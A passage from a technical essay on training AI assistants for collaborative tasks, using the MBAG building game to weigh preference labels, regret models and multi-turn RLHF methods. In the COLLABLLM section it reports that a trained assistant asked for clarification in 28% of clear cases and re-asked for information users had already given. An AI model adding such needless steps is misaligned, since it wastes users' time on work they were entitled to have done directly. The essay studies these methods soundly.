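When the block belongs at the upper site, a rater who can see the blueprint reverses the original ranking. This rater is right about what would have helped, but the assistant had no way to know it, and moving left was the better decision on the evidence it had.

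If the assistant never turns back, a wrong move loses the block, so it should wait. A rater therefore has to know how competent the assistant is before deciding whether a bold move is wise. Early in training, an assistant may well be unable to recover from a wrong turn that it would handle easily after more training.

When the user will place the block at step 3 anyway, a wrong guess does less harm, and moving up becomes better than waiting. Most of the value in this row comes from the user, who would earn 0.810 alone, so moving left adds only 0.054 and moving up 0.036. Waiting adds nothing, although its value is the same as in the original example.

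The last row also applies to a rater who watches a two-step clip and counts only the reward in it. That rater would rank waiting last. With a three-step clip, waiting would come first, because the assistant has placed the block by then and a wrong move hasn't yet led to a reward. Only a four-step clip gives the correct order. At MBAG's discount factor of 0.95, the first 60 steps carry about 95% of the total weight, so raters would need to watch much more than one step, though not whole episodes.

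### How many comparisons a small difference takes

Even a rater who knew all three values in the original example would give poor labels if they were as noisy as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The value of left is 0.034 higher than the value of up. If one point of reward counts as one point of score, as in the earlier comparison of building segments, the rater prefers left to up with probability $\sigma(0.034)$, or 50.9%.

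To tell this from a coin toss, researchers need enough labels for the margin of error to be smaller than the lead. Near an even split, the standard error of the observed share after $n$ comparisons is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so a lead is detectable at 95% confidence when

$$n > \left(\frac{0.98}{p - 0.5}\right)^2.$$

For left against up, this gives about 13,000 comparisons. Comparing a correct placement with an incorrect one, where the gap is 2 points, takes about 7. Both figures are minimums, since a study of that size would still miss the difference about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that left beats up, a study would need about 27,000 comparisons. At MBAG's discount factor, a short delay reduces the discounted reward by less, so the gap shrinks to 0.019 and the minimum rises to about 45,000 comparisons, more than the number of prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward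 model.

These figures support Laidlaw and colleagues' worry, but they depend heavily on how noisy we assume the rater is and on the assumption that only one block is at stake. If the rater were ten times as sensitive to differences in reward, about 130 comparisons would be enough. If instead ten blocks were waiting to be placed at the right site, one per step after the assistant arrives, the gap between left and up would grow to 0.22 and about 310 comparisons would be enough. Movement is therefore easiest to judge when a lot of work depends on it, which is also when a wrong move does the most damage.

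When the gap is small, confusing the two moves also loses little reward. An assistant that gave up 0.034 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9, would lose $0.034/(1-0.9)$ in total, about a third of the reward for one correctly placed block. RLHF also doesn't have to learn which move is better for each pair separately. A reward model can learn from thousands of different situations that moving towards unfinished work tends to be useful, just as a chat reward model doesn't need thousands of labels for each prompt. The number of comparisons needed is therefore a good reason not to trust individual labels on movement, but a weaker reason not to train a reward model on many of them.

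### Raters who can see the blueprint

An MBAG rater would probably see the blueprint, since it is difficult to check a half-built house without it. In the left-or-up example, seeing it does no harm on average. The left site is the correct one in 60% of episodes, so raters who always choose the more useful move will prefer left in 60% of comparisons, and about 100 labels are enough to detect that majority. If raters are as noisy as before, the blueprint doesn't help. The gap between the two moves grows to 0.171 in each comparison, but it favours left in some episodes and up in others, so the overall preference for left is still 50.9%.

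The majority can be wrong when gains and losses differ in size. Suppose that the assistant can place a block that has a 0.6 probability of being right. A right block earns 1, but a wrong one costs 3, perhaps because the user will have to take apart later work to remove it. On average, placing the block is worth

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6,$$

so the assistant should wait, which is worth 0. Yet a rater with the blueprint prefers the placement whenever the block is right, which happens 60% of the time. Each label is accurate, but an assistant that follows the majority will place the block and lose 0.6 on average.

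The penalty of 3 is hypothetical. In MBAG, the penalty for a wrong block is 1, which makes the same placement worth 0.2, so the majority and the average lead to the same judgment. They would be more likely to lead to different judgments in work where some mistakes are much harder to undo than others, such as changing a database.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a general form of this problem, which it calls hidden context. The term covers any information that affects people's comparisons but isn't available to the reward model, such as facts that the rater can observe and the AI system can't. The paper doesn't discuss assistance games, so applying the term to the blueprint is an inference, but the blueprint fits the definition if the reward model receives only the assistant's observations.

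They prove that a reward model fitted in the usual way ranks options by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other options. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any score to any option. If the only options are placing and waiting, placing has the higher Borda count because it wins 60% of comparisons, so the reward model would score it higher.

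In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of the users who give feedback have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which greatly harms the low-income minority just to spare the others a little reading. As with the risky block, the labels record which option people prefer but not how much is at stake.

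More labels will not always solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when comparisons have hidden context, no deterministic method can recover the correct order of average values in every case, even from unlimited comparisons. They also show that the order does come out right when the hidden information adds independent variation of the same kind to every option. That condition fails for the risky block, since the blueprint changes the value of placing but not the value of waiting.

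Noisier raters would do better with the risky block. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they prefer a right placement to waiting 73% of the time and a wrong placement only 5% of the time. Averaged over the two cases, they choose the placement 46% of the time, so the majority correctly favours waiting. The noise helps because these raters are more consistent when the difference is large, so their labels carry some information about the size of the loss. Relying on this would be unwise, because the majority can still be wrong when the loss is smaller. If a wrong block lost 1.6 instead of 3, placing it would still be slightly worse than waiting, at −0.04 on average, but 50.6% of the labels would favour it.

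Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each option instead of one score. Developers can then penalise options whose value varies a lot with the hidden information. The researchers tested this on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On 25.1% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, an ordinary reward model gave the harmful response the higher score. The most cautious version of the new method reduced this to 13.4%, while its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

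The same caution could stop an assistant from placing the risky block, but also from placing one that loses only 1 when wrong and is worth placing on average. MBAG's PPO assistants already tended to build too little, so a general preference for safe actions might make an RLHF baseline look worse than necessary.

Researchers who know the goal can take a more direct approach and show the blueprint to the reward model but not to the assistant. The reward model can then learn that the same placement is good for one house and bad for another. The assistant trains on many houses, so it has to choose actions that do well on average. MBAG's own reward already works this way.

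The raters' comparisons would still have to show how large the gains and losses are. If raters never make mistakes, comparing a wrong block with no block shows only that the wrong block is worse. Comparing longer clips can show how much worse. Suppose a right block adds 1 point and a wrong block subtracts 3. A rater would prefer an empty site to one wrong block plus two right ones, but would prefer one wrong block plus four right ones to an empty site. Those two labels place the penalty for a wrong block between 2 and 4 points.

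### Whether raters look beyond the clip

The usual way to learn from comparisons of clips assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the total reward within the clip. When each clip is a single move, left, up and waiting all have a partial return of 0. The model therefore predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either move in every comparison, so it can't learn anything from their choices.

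People may judge differently. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare clips by regret, which measures how far the actions fall short of the best ones available. For a clip of several steps, they add up the shortfall at each step:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big],$$

where the asterisks mean that the agent behaves optimally from then on. Each term is the advantage under optimal play with its sign reversed.

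In one illustration, Knox and colleagues compare two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading straight at the wall but hasn't hit it. In the second, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape reduces the second clip's reward and the first clip ends before the crash. The second clip has lower regret, and they expect most readers to prefer it.

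In a grid world where each action has a predictable result, the regret model predicted people's preferences better than the partial return model, and the reward functions learned with it produced better policies. A proof also shows that even unlimited comparisons may not identify a suitable reward function under the partial return model if each clip contains only one action. Under the regret model, unlimited comparisons do identify one, provided that they cover every case.

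In the left-or-up example, the regret is 0 for left, 0.022 for waiting and 0.034 for up. If raters judge by regret, comparing two moves gives some information, though very little. Laidlaw and colleagues' question about left and up can be answered under regret but not under partial return. The grid-world result may not carry over to MBAG, however, because regret assumes that raters can recognise the best action. That is much harder when a second player is moving around and the assistant is acting on incomplete information.

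Developers also have to interpret the labels correctly. If people judge by regret but developers assume partial return, the reward model will learn each action's advantage and treat it as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this mistake. In the example, the model would score "up" at −0.034, though its actual reward is 0. An assistant that always took the highest-scoring action would still act well, since the advantage already includes the action's effect on later rewards.

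This distinction rarely matters for chat, which may be why standard RLHF software doesn't handle it. When the episode ends after one response, $Q$ is the reward for that response. $V$ is the same for any two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues make the same point about language models in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), and they expect the choice of preference model to matter more as training moves to longer tasks.

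They also distinguish two ways of judging an action whose result depends partly on luck. Regret measures the quality of the decision. Change in expected return is the reward in a clip plus the value at its end minus the value at its start. In the left-or-up example, the value is 0.832 before the assistant moves left. Once the user's first action reveals the site, the value is either 0.900 or 0.729, a rise of 0.068 or a fall of 0.103. The regret is 0 in both cases. A rater who follows change in expected return will therefore mark down the best available move 40% of the time.

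Raters can learn to judge the way the software assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed some participants the regret or partial return of each clip, trained others to apply a preference model based on one of those two measures, and changed only the wording of the question for a third group. Showing the numbers and training people both brought preferences close to the intended model. But in a follow-up that required people to apply their training to a new task, their preferences did not conform to one of the two models at all, possibly because the study was tiring. Changing the question had significant effects only for some combinations of model and setting.

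Showing raters the regret of each move would not help in MBAG. The researchers would first have to calculate $Q$, and if they could do that, they could train the assistant on $Q$ directly and leave out the raters.

### What raters expect the assistant to do next

Regret measures an action against perfect play, but the assistant that learns from the labels won't play perfectly. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters judge an action by its advantage for an agent with the abilities they imagine the assistant has. In the left-or-up example, a rater who thinks the assistant can correct a wrong turn will prefer left to waiting, while one who thinks it can't will prefer waiting, even if the two agree about everything else.

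Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such expectations affect people's labels. One group of participants watched a video of a simulated self-driving car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely. A second group saw the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

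The researchers collected data from 259 people. They kept 146 after checks on attention and data quality, then removed a few at random to leave 46 in each group. They analysed only answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the car crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would prefer caution more strongly about 66% of the time, counting ties as half.

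Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The study is therefore evidence that a very good and a very bad demonstration lead to different labels, but it doesn't establish how far ordinary raters are from an accurate view. The analysis also excluded everyone's less confident answers, which could have skewed the comparison, because seeing a crash might change how confident people feel as well as what they prefer.

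A separate simulation tested how a rater's wrong expectations affect training. An agent crossed a small grid with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares that each deducted 200. The agent made random moves at a fixed rate, and a simulated rater labeled its actions based on an assumed rate that was sometimes wrong. When the agent made no random moves, it scored 7.92 with a rater who assumed none and 3.47 with one who assumed a rate of 50%. When half of its moves were random, it scored −7.36 with the accurate rater and −8.45 with one who assumed no random moves. When the rater overestimated the agent's control, the agent learned from the labels to walk close to the cliffs.

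The agent did not always score higher when the rater's expectations were accurate. At a rate of 10%, it scored 3.11 when the rater expected perfect control and 1.47 when the rater expected the correct rate. At 30%, it scored only a little higher with the accurate rater (−3.70 versus −4.07), and the margins of error overlapped slightly.

Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much rater error can reduce the trained agent's return in single-action comparisons, the kind that Laidlaw and colleagues considered for MBAG. If the rater's estimate of one action's value is off by $\delta$, the agent loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in expected return, which is $20\delta$ at MBAG's discount factor. The proof assumes that raters apply their beliefs without noise and that the problem is small, with the agent storing a separate decision for each state. A neural network might do worse, because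 a bad label in one situation can change its behaviour in others.

They advise showing raters recent, representative examples of the agent's behaviour and repeating this as the agent improves. That would be easy in MBAG, because the researchers can record the current assistant playing with the simulated user at any point. If they showed only its best episodes, raters would start to approve of risks that the assistant can't yet handle.

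### Feedback that changes as the assistant improves

Raters who follow an assistant's progress may also change their standards. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told participants that the dog was bad, alright or good at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for the first two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary.

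Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. On average, people whose dog had been bad praised the first step of the third round as an improvement (9.8), while people whose dog had been alright (−18.3) or good (−10.8) criticized the same step. The first group's ratings differed significantly from those of the other two.

The advantage function behaves the same way. Suppose the assistant in the left-or-up example always starts by moving up, which is worth 0.797. Waiting then has an advantage of 0.013. Once the assistant has learned to move left instead, waiting has an advantage of −0.022. A rater who reports advantages will first encourage waiting and later discourage it, even though their view of what waiting achieves hasn't changed.

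This is a problem for a reward model trained on ratings collected throughout training, because the same action would appear with both positive and negative ratings and the model couldn't account for the difference. Having raters compare two actions from the same point avoids most of the problem, because $V$ is the same for both and cancels, leaving only the difference in $Q$. That difference can still change during training, since $Q$ depends on how the assistant will continue, but raising the standard for every action at once doesn't affect the comparison.

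MacGlashan and colleagues instead designed COACH, an algorithm that assumes feedback will change. It has no reward model. It makes an action more likely when a person approves of it and less likely when the person disapproves. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if the feedback equals the advantage. People can only approximate the advantage, because they have to estimate the learner's policy by watching the learner. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) contrasts COACH with TAMER, an earlier method that assumes feedback on an action doesn't depend on how well the learner currently performs. Under that assumption, a trainer who stops praising a skill the learner has mastered can cause the learner to unlearn it.

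COACH is evidence that people can usefully judge single actions. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to teach five behaviours to a wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. People react more slowly than that, so the algorithm applies their feedback to actions from a fraction of a second earlier. A later version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) used only three responses, −1, 0 and 1, and worked with a delay of just over a second.

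A person could not rate every action in an MBAG training run. Laidlaw and colleagues' settings imply that their best PPO assistant trained on about 4.9 million steps, and rating one step per second would take 57 days without a break. People would have to rate a small sample, and a reward model would have to score the rest.

Every action in the virtual dog study was a movement, and people could tell a useful step from a wasteful one because they knew where the dog was supposed to go, they could see the whole route, and nobody else was moving. An MBAG rater with the blueprint also knows the goal, but has to guess which part of the house the user will build next before deciding whether the assistant should go left or up.

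## Methods that score single turns in a collaboration

A chat message does more than a step in Minecraft, but a single message can still be hard to rate. When a user's request is vague, a chatbot can answer it or ask for details. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rater can't tell which is better without seeing how the user replies and what the chatbot does next. Similarly, asking too high a price seems like a mistake unless it is part of a seller's longer plan to sell for more.

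Some researchers who train conversational assistants avoid this problem by comparing finished conversations. Others simulate what would follow a message or show the scorer the user's goal. Their experiments use a simulated user and include the kind of preference-based baselines that Laidlaw and colleagues left out.

### Comparing finished conversations

Shani and colleagues ask a judge to compare two whole conversations that start from the same prompt. A reward model $r$ learns to predict the judge's choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, but it scores only finished conversations. The value of sending message $y_h$ at point $x_h$ is then

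$$Q^{\pi}(x_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\, r(x_{H+1}) - \alpha \sum_{h'=h}^{H} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)[x_{h'}] \;\Big|\; x_h, y_h \Big].$$

Here $H$ is the number of messages the assistant sends and $x_{H+1}$ is the finished conversation. The second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model $\mu$, summed over the remaining messages. Apart from the penalty, this is an ordinary action value with a single reward at the end of the conversation, so nobody has to rate the message itself. The judge has an advantage over the assistant because it sees how the conversation turned out.

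They call this multi-turn RLHF. In their main test, a teacher model explains a topic to a student model that prefers a certain way of learning, such as class discussion, which the teacher doesn't know at first. The feedback came from a judge model, Google's Gemini Ultra, rather than from people. With a teacher of 3 billion parameters, the judge chose multi-turn RLHF over SFT 90% of the time, and over RLHF trained on comparisons of single messages 82% of the time. With a teacher of 770 million parameters, it chose multi-turn over single-message RLHF only 55% of the time. Single-message RLHF still beat SFT with both teachers (71% and 79%), although it relied on the kind of judgement that Laidlaw and colleagues thought too difficult in MBAG.

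A second experiment used a task with a known reward, selling a car to a simulated customer for as much as possible. Shani and colleagues generated preferences from the sale prices. Using only these preferences, multi-turn RLHF scored 53.2 and MTPO, their own algorithm, scored 58.6, compared with 58.4 for reinforcement learning on the price itself. MTPO has no reward model. It trains the assistant to produce conversations that a preference model favours over those of its current version. Researchers who know the blueprint could label MBAG episodes in the same way, without human raters. However, the experiment does not test assistance, because the customer's interests conflict with the dealer's.

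*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ColBench, a set of tasks that is much closer to an assistance game. In its programming task, the assistant receives a short description of a Python function, with many details left out. A simulated user can see a reference program and answers the assistant's questions in plain language, but doesn't write code. After at most ten rounds, the assistant submits its function and earns 1 if the function passes all ten hidden tests, or 0 otherwise. The other task is to reproduce a web page that only the simulated user can see. The assistant writes a version, and the user describes how it differs from the original.

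Zhou and colleagues ran two baselines on these tasks. Rejection fine-tuning trains the assistant to imitate its own messages from conversations that ended in success. Multi-turn DPO also learns from failures. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains the assistant on pairs of chosen and rejected outputs without first fitting a reward model. In the multi-turn version, each pair consists of two conversations about the same task, and the one with the higher final score is the chosen one.

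Without further training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a fully correct program in 22.4% of tasks. Rejection fine-tuning raised this to 28.2% and multi-turn DPO to 34.4%. Zhou and colleagues observed that rejection fine-tuning often just taught the model to memorise solutions to the training tasks. Multi-turn DPO reduced this problem, but it doesn't distinguish between the messages in a conversation, so if the assistant asks one useful question and three pointless ones before succeeding, training reinforces all four.

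### Simulating what follows a message

To find out which message mattered, researchers can continue the conversation from each candidate message and compare the results. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, define the multiturn-aware reward of a reply $m_j$ as

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{t_{j+1:K} \sim P(\cdot \mid t_{1:j})}\big[R^*(t_{1:K} \mid g)\big],$$

where $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the reply, $t_{j+1:K}$ is a possible continuation, and $g$ is the user's goal. The score for a whole conversation $t$ is

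$$R^*(t \mid g) \approx S(\text{Extract}(t), y_g) - \min[\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}(t), 1] + R_{\text{LLM}}(t).$$

The first term compares the final product with a reference answer $y_g$, the second penalises long conversations, and the third is a language model's rating of qualities such as engagement. The score therefore uses the reference answer and a sample of what happens next, and the assistant has neither when it writes the reply.

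A language model plays the user, with instructions to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes. Wu and colleagues sample three continuations for each reply and stop each after at most two further turns. This covers much of a typical conversation, since conversations in their training data averaged about five turns.

One of their examples shows why looking ahead matters. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A gives code that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't want. Reply B asks what the user needs. A rating of immediate helpfulness favours A because it looks more complete. A check for correct code gives both replies 0, since A is wrong and B contains no solution. The multiturn-aware reward strongly favours B once the simulation is long enough for the user to answer and the assistant to write the code.

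Wu and colleagues created three tasks: writing a document, writing code, and solving mathematics problems with a simulated user. The first two assistants in the table are a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the same model with a prompt that tells it to ask questions. The other four received further training with the multiturn-aware reward. The last column shows a language model's ratings of interactivity, averaged over the three tasks.

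| Assistant | Document similarity | Code pass rate | Maths accuracy | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 37.3 |
| Base model with prompt | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 47.2 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% | 56.0 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 56.9 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% | 59.6 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 68.0 |

All four trained assistants learned from the new reward, so SFT, PPO and DPO are not baselines in the usual sense. SFT, for example, imitated the replies with the highest reward. The table therefore compares ways of using the reward, and the only baselines that don't use it are the two untrained assistants.

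The gains in task performance are modest. The model trained with online DPO solved eight more of the 200 mathematics problems than the prompted model, a gap of four percentage points. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of that gap is about 3.5 points, so it is weak evidence by itself. Interactivity rose much more, but the training reward includes a language model's rating of similar qualities, so the assistant was trained on something close to what the test measures.

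A separate experiment on the document task comes closer to a comparison with RLHF. Wu and colleagues replaced the multiturn-aware reward with a language model's rating of how helpful each reply was. They also tried their full reward without look-ahead. Both variants produced worse documents, longer conversations and less interaction than the versions with one to three turns of look-ahead.

The trained assistant also asked for clarification when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it did so in 28% of clear cases, up from 10% for the base model. In ambiguous cases, it asked 53% of the time, up from 16%.

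In one study, 201 people each wrote a document with the base model, the prompted model or the trained assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the base model. One participant complained that it asked for information they had already given. This is good evidence that training with a simulated user can help real users, but the study doesn't separate the effect of looking ahead from the effect of any extra training on collaborative writing.

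For one baseline, Shani and colleagues also simulated the rest of the conversation from two different teacher messages and had the judge compare the results. For another, the judge saw only the messages and guessed which would be better for the conversation. RLHF did about equally well with both sets of labels, and multi-turn RLHF beat both. One explanation they suggest is that the simulations estimate a message's value when the old teacher continues the conversation, and this estimate becomes inaccurate as the teacher changes during training. Online DPO in COLLABLLM avoids this by running new simulations with the current assistant. It did slightly better than offline DPO on all three tasks, although it also had more training.

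### Showing the scorer the answer

SWEET-RL gives the scorer more information instead of simulating the future. It trains a critic, a model that scores the assistant's messages during training and has no role afterwards. The critic can read the reference program or see the reference web page. Let $o_t$ be the conversation before the assistant's message $a_t$, and let $c$ be the hidden reference. Zhou and colleagues take two conversations about the same task, one with a higher final score (+) than the other (−), and train the critic $A_\theta$ to minimise

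$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_t A_\theta(o_t^+, a_t^+, c) - \beta \sum_t A_\theta(o_t^-, a_t^-, c)\Big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with each conversation's score divided among its messages. The critic can learn advantages because, without discounting, a conversation's advantages add up to its final reward minus its starting value, apart from randomness in the user's replies. Both conversations begin with the same task, so the starting value cancels in the comparison.

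The critic is a language model. It scores a message by how much more likely each token is under the trained critic than under a frozen copy of the original model, averaged over the message's tokens. After training the critic, Zhou and colleagues sample 16 messages at each point in a recorded conversation and rank them by score. They then train the assistant with DPO, using a message from the top half as the chosen response and one from the bottom half as the rejected response. This stage doesn't need a simulated user because the conversations are already recorded.

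The results on the programming task show how much depends on the details of the critic.

| Training method | Programs passing all tests |
|---|---|
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL with a separate numerical output for the score | 36.2% |
| Multi-turn DPO | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference program | 31.2% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 28.2% |
| No further training | 22.4% |
| SWEET-RL without averaging over tokens | 3.6% |

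The model trained with SWEET-RL scored 40.4%, the same as GPT-4o, a much larger model. SWEET-RL's six-point lead over multi-turn DPO is about 2.8 standard errors with 1,000 test tasks, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of tasks. But scoring each message separately helped only when the critic had access to the reference program, which shows what the user wanted. Without that access, training with a critic did worse than multi-turn DPO, which has no critic.

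Zhou and colleagues also gave an ordinary language model the reference program and asked it to choose the best message at each turn. This helped only a little, and they found that length and formatting easily skewed its choices away from useful messages. With 3,000 training examples, SWEET-RL did worse than multi-turn DPO, and it did better only with more data.

SWEET-RL is evidence for showing the blueprint to an MBAG reward model and hiding it from the assistant. But ranking the messages discards the sizes of the critic's scores, so it has the same weakness as the labels for the risky block. A guess that is usually right can outrank a question even when a wrong guess does far more harm than asking. This matters less in ColBench, where a question uses only one of ten rounds and a correct program earns the same reward whether or not the assistant asked.

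### Giving each turn its own reward

Some tasks provide a reward during the interaction as well as at the end. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, compare three ways to use such rewards:

- a terminal reward, which counts only the final result;
- a delayed reward, which adds up the rewards from all turns and gives the total at the end;
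- a per-turn reward, which gives each reward at the turn that earned it.

The second and third give the same total, so any difference between them comes from how easily the model learns which turn earned what.

They first tested this on a language model that searches Wikipedia and then answers a question. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem and measures how many standard deviations each attempt's reward lies above or below the group's average. Ordinary GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same credit. For per-turn rewards, Wei and colleagues instead give turn $k$ of a $K$-turn attempt the credit

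$$A_{(k)} = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} \alpha^{\,l-k} A^I_{(l)} + \alpha^{K-k} A^O,$$

where $A^I_{(l)}$ compares rewards at turn $l$, $A^O$ compares final results, and $\alpha$ reduces the weight of later turns. The model answered 50% of questions correctly with per-turn rewards and 33% with delayed rewards. With a terminal reward, it stopped using the search tool and answered none correctly.

This version of GRPO samples $G$ alternatives at every turn before the last, so the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of turns $K$, as $G^{K-1}$. A two-turn search takes $G$ attempts, no more than ordinary GRPO. With only two alternatives per turn, a ten-turn conversation would take 512 attempts, and a 1,500-step MBAG episode would take about $10^{451}$.

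PPO can use per-turn rewards without this branching because it learns to estimate the value of each point in the interaction. In a larger test on seven sets of questions, a language model judged each turn and PPO trained the searcher. Per-turn rewards raised average accuracy from 43.2% with a terminal reward to 44.7%, a much smaller gain than in the two-turn experiment. Training was also more stable with per-turn rewards.

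Wei and colleagues then treated each turn of a search as a separate one-step problem, much as standard RLHF does with chat. Accuracy fell to 29.3% with per-turn rewards. The model often received high ratings for individual turns but gave wrong final answers. Rating single actions in MBAG could fail in the same way if training ignored how each action affects the rest of the episode.

None of these experiments involved a human or simulated partner, but one involved movement in Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid and can't pull them back. The model could make up to three moves per turn for three turns, and PPO with per-turn rewards solved more puzzles than the alternatives. The model earned rewards for boxes on targets, correct formatting and solved puzzles, and received a small penalty for each step that left the puzzle unsolved. These rewards didn't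 require anyone to judge whether one move was better than another. MBAG already rewards each correct block similarly.

### Removing one player's contribution

A reward at the right time still doesn't show which player earned it. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, give player $i$ the credit

$$\Delta_i = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\neg i},$$

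where $R_{\text{joint}}$ is the result with everyone present and $R_{\neg i}$ is the result without player $i$. In their experiments, one language model writes out some reasoning about a mathematics problem and a second uses it to produce the answer. To measure what the first model contributed, they have the second answer the same problem alone. They can't do the reverse, because without the second model there is no answer to score, so that model learns from a mixture of the joint and solo results.

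The comparison method gives both models the joint reward. On a test of 500 problems, counterfactual credit beat it for all four base models, but only by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Other results varied. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, one model rose from 20% to 35% and another fell from 57.5% to 45%. These are single runs, and counterfactual credit used more computation, so the experiments support it only weakly.

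It suits MBAG better in one respect, since the user can build without the assistant. In the earlier example, the assistant places one wrong block while the user places five right ones, for a joint score of +4. If the user alone would have scored +5, the assistant's credit is −1. If the assistant instead clears some ground, which lets the user place five blocks rather than two, its credit is +3, although it placed nothing.

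Li and colleagues show that subtracting the solo result leaves the average direction of training unchanged, as long as the solo result doesn't depend on what the player did in the joint attempt. The subtraction also reduces noise if the solo result is a good enough guide to the joint one. In MBAG, it would help cancel differences between large and small houses and between fast and slow users.

Researchers can apply the same idea to a single action by replacing it with waiting and letting play continue. In the left-or-up example, this gives moving left a credit of 0.022 and moving up a credit of −0.013. Both credits have the right sign, and no rater has to compare the two moves, but such small numbers are difficult to measure.

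### From ten messages to 1,500 steps

Laidlaw and colleagues infer from the usual form of RLHF for chat that an MBAG version would compare single actions. But Shani and colleagues had compared whole conversations a year earlier, in a paper that Laidlaw and colleagues cite in their introduction.

Studies have run both multi-turn RLHF and multi-turn DPO with a second agent in the conversation. Preference-based baselines are therefore practical in joint tasks with a few substantial turns and a simulated partner, although the preferences in these studies came from programs and language models. That these baselines are practical does not mean the simulated partner is realistic.

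Researchers could run a similar baseline in MBAG by having the assistant and the simulated user build the same house twice, using the blueprint to decide which attempt went better, and training on the pair with multi-turn DPO. Labeling would take little effort, but learning from the labels would be harder than in ColBench because an MBAG episode contains so many actions.

The longer the episodes being compared, the more labels it takes to tell whether a single action was good. Suppose every action adds or subtracts one point at random. We compare an episode in which one particular action added a point with one in which it subtracted a point, while the other actions vary. If each episode has 10 actions, the episode with the good action wins about 68% of comparisons, and detecting the difference at 95% confidence takes about 30 labels. With 1,500 actions, it wins 51.5% of comparisons, and detecting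 the difference takes about 4,500 labels. Clips of 60 actions would need about 180 labels. MBAG researchers would probably do better to compare 60-action clips than full episodes, since 60 steps also cover most of the discounted reward that follows an action.

Looking ahead by simulation has a similar problem. If a clarifying question raises an assistant's chance of success from 30% to 50%, about 45 simulated endings per option are enough to detect the improvement. In the earlier example, moving left is worth only 0.022 more than waiting. If the total varies with a standard deviation of one block over the rest of play, detecting that gap takes about 16,000 simulations per option. Training can average over many similar situations, but three simulations per action would still give a far noisier signal in MBAG than in chat.

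The assistant also has a different role in ColBench and COLLABLLM, where the user supplies information and the assistant writes the finished product. A good product is therefore fairly direct evidence of good assistance. In MBAG, the user can build most of the house, so a high score may be weak evidence of good assistance. MBAG's players also act at the same time, so the user may place a block for reasons unrelated to the assistant's last move, whereas a chat user reads a message and then replies to it.

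SWEET-RL's critic also has the advantage of starting as a language model that can already relate a question to a program. An MBAG critic would have to learn from recordings of play why an action such as a step to the left might matter. Even with its advantage, SWEET-RL's critic needed more than 3,000 examples to overtake multi-turn DPO.

Making MBAG's turns longer might help. Researchers could treat everything the assistant does until it places its next block as one turn, so that a rater or critic would judge "walked to the north wall and placed a stone block" instead of each step. Wei and colleagues' Sokoban experiment does this on a small scale by grouping up to three moves. In MBAG, the main difficulty would be deciding how to score an assistant that walks towards a wall and then stops because the user got there first.

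## Reinforcement learning on the shared reward

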